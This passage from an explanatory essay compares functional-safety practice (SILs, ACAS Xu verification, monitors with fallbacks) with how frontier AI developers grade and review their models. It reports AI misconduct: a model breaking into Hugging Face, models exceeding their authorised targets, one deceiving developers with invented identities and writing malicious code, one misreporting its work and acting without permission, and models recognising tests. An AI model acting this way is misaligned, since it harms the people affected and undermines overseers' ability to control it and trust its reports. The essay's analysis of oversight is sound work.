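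Accuracy can also make a model look much better than it is. In this example, an obstacle is in view for five seconds in every 10,000 hours. A program that always reported a clear track would be right on more than 99.9999% of images but miss every obstacle.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues are right that ordinary accuracy figures do not support a SIL claim, though the figures also do not show how far a model is from meeting a SIL. Their more serious concern is that even a very accurate model may fail on inputs unlike its training data. The 30,000 test obstacles would be little help with a kind of obstacle nobody had thought to include.

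### ACAS Xu, a network with a specification

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is an unusually favourable case for a neural network. Its designers used a model of how two aircraft might move to calculate a large table of scores in advance. The original system looks up the current situation in this table and chooses the advice with the best score. It can advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

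The table takes up about 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft computer, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce its scores. One well-known version has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft are at similar heights. Each network's five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons, with about 13,300 weights. Together, the 45 networks have about 600,000 weights, which fit in 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

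These networks avoid the first problem with learned components because the table is a specification. A computer can compare a network's advice with every entry in the table and identify exactly where they disagree.

Checking the network at each entry does not test the inputs between entries. Two neighbouring entries might both give "turn left" while the network outputs "turn right" for a position halfway between them. To rule this out, engineers need a proof that covers a whole region of inputs.

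Such a proof is possible because each neuron only adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once we know which neurons are passing on zero, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of zero and positive outputs. In 2017 Katz and colleagues at Stanford presented Reluplex, a program that can avoid trying most of them. They used it to prove, for many of the networks, that the advice would never be "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close, straight ahead and approaching. For some other properties it found inputs on which a network broke the rule, which is just as useful to a developer.

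A perfect copy of the table will repeat any mistake its designers made, such as a wrong assumption about how other aircraft behave. DO-178 has the same weakness when the requirements are bad.

The method is also hard to extend to other learned systems. A network that recognises pedestrians may have millions of neurons, and no table lists the correct answer for every possible image. An engineer can prove that the network's answer stays the same when an image changes very slightly, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues recommend such proofs. But the unchanged answer could be wrong, and the proof would not cover a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume.

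A proof that covers only some situations can still be useful. In 2021 Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid version of ACAS Xu that keeps the parts of the lookup table covering situations where nobody has proved that the networks behave acceptably. In flight, a simple check determines whether the current situation is in a verified region. If it is, the network gives the advice; otherwise, the table does. The check never has to judge whether the advice itself is safe.

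### How a monitor and fallback work

Few learned components have a trusted table to fall back on. A more general design adds a simple conventional monitor that can block the learned component's output. Skoglund and colleagues apply this design to a model that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway, where the heating sustains itself.

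The design works as follows:

1. Engineers describe the danger in terms of things that a simple device can measure, in this case the battery's voltage and temperature.
2. They set limits that leave enough time to act before the battery becomes dangerous.
3. The AI model estimates the charge while the monitor reads the voltage and temperature for itself.
4. If the readings are within the limits, the estimate goes to the rest of the car.
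5. If they are not, the monitor blocks the estimate and the car can stop charging.

The monitor only has to check whether it is still safe to continue, which it can do without calculating the correct charge. Developers can therefore apply the strict safety requirements to a small program they can verify, and use the AI for its better performance in normal driving. If the monitor is simple enough, an assessor might even estimate its probability of perfection, as Littlewood and Rushby did for a reactor's backup.

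This works fully only if the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure of the AI. Otherwise, as Skoglund and colleagues point out, some of the safety requirements stay with the model. In their example, they assign several kinds of failure to the AI part, including an estimate stuck at a plausible value. Developers have to address these failures under ISO/PAS 8800.

Timing matters as much as detection. A factory truck moves at speed v, its monitor and brakes take T seconds to respond, and it then slows down at a rate a. The monitor has to act while the distance to the nearest obstacle is still at least

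vT + v² / (2a).

A truck moving at 2 metres per second, with a response time of half a second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, travels 1 metre before it starts braking and 2 metres while braking, so it needs 3 metres to stop. A monitor that waited until an obstacle was 2 metres away would identify the danger correctly but too late to prevent a collision. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the truck needs 5 metres. The engineers therefore have to check the safe action, here braking, as carefully as the monitor, in all the conditions where the truck might need it.

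Having a safe action that engineers can check makes the design simple. Stopping a slow truck is usually safe, and an engineer can calculate whether it has room to stop. In ACAS Xu no single action is always safe, because a turn that avoids one aircraft may be the wrong choice in a slightly different position. Its fallback has to be the original table, which is itself a complete controller. ISO/IEC accepts that a technical supervisor may not be feasible for a component that makes very complex decisions.

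Developers could then ask a person to supervise the system, but ISO/IEC warns that this may not reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, an automated car is driving slowly because it has detected black ice. The driver cannot see the ice, does not understand why the car is going so slowly, and takes over.

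## How AI developers grade frontier models

A guard on a metal press has one job, and engineers can work out what happens if it fails. A general-purpose model might write a tax program or answer a chemist's questions, and its developers cannot list every job it will have, so they grade it by what it can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set capability thresholds for their frontier (most advanced) models, and a model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds are the nearest thing general-purpose AI has to safety integrity levels (SILs).

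### The thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets four thresholds and describes, for each, what a developer should be able to argue convincingly.

| The model could | The developer should show that |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
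| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-funded teams will not either |
| Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, in an organisation that relies on it heavily | It will not commit such sabotage |
| Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | No user, thief or company insider can cause a catastrophe with it, and it is unlikely to cause one by itself |

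Anthropic used to attach a fixed list of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, to each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it also committed to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A rewrite in February 2026 changed both policies. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its present safeguards, but found fixed lists too rigid for future models. It now recommends the right-hand column of the table to the whole industry without promising to meet it alone, because it believes that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

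OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for both before release, and for Critical models during development too.

When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it had not yet specified what it would do about a Critical model, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. The company needed an answer by August 2026, when it found that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for its upcoming model Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding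 each step.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. If tests suggest that a model is nearing one, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to the 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

### Comparing a threshold with a SIL

The pressure vessel that needed a SIL 3 shutdown system shows which steps the developers leave out.

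| Step | Shutdown system for the vessel | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What receives the level | One safety function in one plant | The whole model, wherever people use it |
| Starting point | An accident: the vessel bursts | An ability, such as helping to make a weapon |
| How often the danger arises | 0.2 times a year | No estimate required |
| Other protection | A relief valve that fails one time in ten | Described, usually without a failure rate |
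| Tolerable frequency | Once in 100,000 years | None stated |
| Result | A failure probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3 | Safeguards, or an argument that they are good enough |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states a tolerable failure rate, and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework did not either. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument", and OpenAI wants the risks "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI has a separate framework for meeting legal requirements. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that it covers events that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but these figures are thresholds for severity and don't set a tolerable frequency.

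A SIL also grades how reliable a protection must be, whereas a capability threshold grades how dangerous a model is. Reaching the threshold means the developer should take care, but the threshold doesn't specify how reliable the safeguards must be.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that 20 groups a year seriously try to get a model's help with a biological weapon. If the safeguards fail to stop them, one group in 1,000 will go on to cause a pandemic. With no safeguards at all, the rate would be

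20 × 0.001 = 0.02 pandemics a year.

This is the same as the rate at which the vessel would burst with only its relief valve. But a pandemic is far worse than a burst vessel, so suppose that people would tolerate one only once in ten million years. The safeguards could then fail with a probability of at most

10⁻⁷ / 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁶,

which is lower than IEC 61508 lets anyone claim for a single safety system.

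Nobody knows the real values of the 20 and the one in 1,000, and a tenfold error in either would change the answer by one SIL. Unlike plant faults, attackers look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, and they can share one that works. A filter that stops 99.9% of test prompts may not stop anyone who has read about the other 0.1%. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet even its first threshold's standard, because attackers keep adapting.

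These are good reasons not to publish a precise number. But without one, a "strong argument" is whatever the people approving it will accept. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

Developers could more easily assign a SIL to a safeguard than to the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor that watches models during training and testing. It is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In functional safety terms, this arrangement is a safety function. Engineers could ask what share of dangerous actions it misses and how much damage an agent could do in an hour, just as they would compare a truck's braking distance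 with the distance to an obstacle.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But whether a model gets a safeguard depends on its grade. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitor was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. As with Boeing's rating of MCAS, a low grade removed the protection that would be needed if the grade was wrong.

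### Khlaaf's argument

In March 2023, before any of the three companies had published such a policy, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued that nobody could assess the risk of a general-purpose model as a whole. Risk depends on the severity and likelihood of harm, and both depend on where and how people use the system. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) therefore wanted developers to first define an operating envelope, the conditions in which the system is designed to work properly.

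Khlaaf took the idea of an operational envelope from the operational design domain of driverless cars. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular design of aircraft and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Because general-purpose models have no such envelope, Khlaaf considered their risks intractable to evaluate. She proposed assessing each application separately, including its users, how they interact with the model, the groups it might harm and the assets it could affect.

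Khlaaf also objected to equating alignment, or making a system behave as people intend, with safety. To a safety engineer, intended behaviour is a requirement like any other, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone. In her example, a driverless car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn could do so while forcing other drivers to brake hard. It therefore needs a separate safety requirement not to change lanes if this would make anyone else accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

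The Warsaw A320 had the same problem, since its software delayed the brakes exactly as specified. A model that helps someone design a weapon is also doing what its user intended. Developers' thresholds for weapons account for this by covering harm from a model that works well.

Assessing each application separately suits a hospital that wants a model to book appointments, because the hospital controls what the model can see and do. It is less suitable when the danger comes from someone who deliberately uses a model outside the assessed application, such as a criminal who uses a coding assistant to attack a network.

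### The reply from safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) partly answers Khlaaf by describing arguments that a system is safe enough to release to certain users or for certain tasks. Those limits give the developer an operating envelope, though usually a much wider one than an aircraft's.

Another kind of argument doesn't need an envelope. If experts try hard to get a model to help with a cyberattack and it can't, then it can't in any application, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, have written a template for such an "inability" argument. Capability thresholds make sense for the same reason. As long as a model is well below them, a developer can rule out some of the worst harms without knowing how people will use it.

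The argument that a model is unable to cause harm stops working once the model becomes capable. OpenAI could not make this argument about cyberattacks after it rated Astra as Critical. Anthropic expects the case that models will not commit sabotage to rest at first on what they cannot do, and later on monitoring, restricted access and evidence that they do not tend to deceive people. How well these work depends on the conditions of use, so Khlaaf's objection applies again.

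Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, support safety cases for frontier AI but think that most proposals use the name without enough of the method. Developers typically finish a model, test it for dangerous behaviour and then argue that it is safe to release. In older industries, a safety case covers a system from the first design decisions until it is taken out of use. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout development, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence.

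Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the arguments themselves. One template contains the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and lists evidence directly beneath it, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

OpenAI's guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, answer part of this criticism. They propose requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning can continue. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

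According to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the documents have to cover how the developers train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. Someone other than the main author looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Training pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time.

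Proposals for a common grade, comparable to a SIL, are less developed. Khlaaf adapted a risk index from an American military standard, which combines each hazard's probability with its severity, but she left estimating the probabilities to later research. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that one measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could make levels comparable between companies, but it is another measure of ability and does not measure how often the safeguards fail.

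### Models that know they are being tested

Statistical testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A reactor protection system meets this condition if the test signals are realistic, because it cannot distinguish a simulated emergency from a real one. Frontier models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, described more signs than before that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

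The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let p be the chance that a model does something forbidden on a task in real use, and r the share of tests that it recognises. If it always behaves well in those tests, each test will reveal the problem with probability (1 − r)p. For 95% confidence, the number of clean tests needed is about

3 / ((1 − r)p).

To show that p is below one in 1,000, testers need 3,000 clean tests if the model recognises none of them as tests and 30,000 if it recognises 90%, and no number is enough if it recognises all of them. The same arithmetic applies to sensors whose users report only some failures.

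In practice, nobody knows how often a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may do so without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The most important tests may also be the easiest to recognise, because a convenient opportunity to steal a password looks more contrived than a request to fix a spreadsheet.

Results for GPT-6 Astra, the model released before GPT-6.1, show that a clean record is hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

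The fall could be a real improvement. But Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, thought its suddenness suggested "whack-a-mole", in which developers suppress particular behaviours and leave the cause in place. The newsletter Transformer, which quotes him, also describes a separate simulation of that summer's incidents by the AI Security Institute, in which Astra wrote malicious code for an outside software project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers.

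The two tests differed in ways that could explain the results, and neither gives a failure rate for ordinary use. Still, the rate was zero in one test and above zero in another test of similar behaviour. The model recognising the test is only one possible explanation for the difference. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* uses OpenAI's results to argue that Astra was more likely than Sol to write down reasoning about pretending to be aligned in many of the tests.

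### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it had become worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

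In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The public accounts compare the model with its predecessor but do not state where the bar was or give a maximum rate of dishonest reports or unauthorised actions. In contrast, Sizewell B's software had a stated limit of one failure in 1,000 demands.

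Comparing each model with the last one can let the total risk grow. Suppose an old model and a new one each exceed their authority on one task in 1,000. If users trust the new model with ten times as many tasks, it will do so ten times as often, and each incident may be worse because the model can do more. An engineer allocating a SIL would require a lower failure probability to compensate.

Test awareness makes OpenAI's decision easier to defend. A model that identifies a situation as a possible test will probably behave better than usual, so a poor result likely understates the problem. This makes failing an alignment test stronger evidence than passing one.

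Outsiders could check very little of this. News reports described the two problems without giving scores, and nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the tests because the company did not release the model. Outsiders could see that the company had given up a planned product, which is reasonable evidence that its tests can affect a release, but not how close the decision was or whether a slightly better model would have been safe.

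### Who checks the grade

British nuclear guidance and IEC 61508 at SIL 4 both call for assessors to report to different managers from the developers. Many of the people who check American aircraft work for the manufacturer, but the FAA can still refuse to certify the aircraft.

AI developers mostly make the final decision themselves. At Anthropic, internal experts write a report on the risks, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the company's case depends heavily on other developers' models already posing similar risks.

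Anthropic requires an outside review if a model reaches the automated research threshold and the public report omits important information, or if the trust asks for one. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. They see an almost complete version of the report and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. The September guidelines also give several senior people, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, a veto over training runs. But the head of research runs the department whose work is under review, a conflict of interest that separate management is meant to avoid.

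OpenAI has moved closer to nuclear practice by letting outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. They can examine the safeguards and monitoring as well as the finished model, much as a British nuclear assessor checks how the supplier worked as well as the product. OpenAI agreed to these assessments voluntarily, whereas a nuclear operator has to satisfy its regulator.

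A developer's employees know its models best, but their managers can press them to approve work too quickly, as happened at Boeing. There are also few outside reviewers for frontier models. Anthropic calls its reviews an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for them, and it thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.
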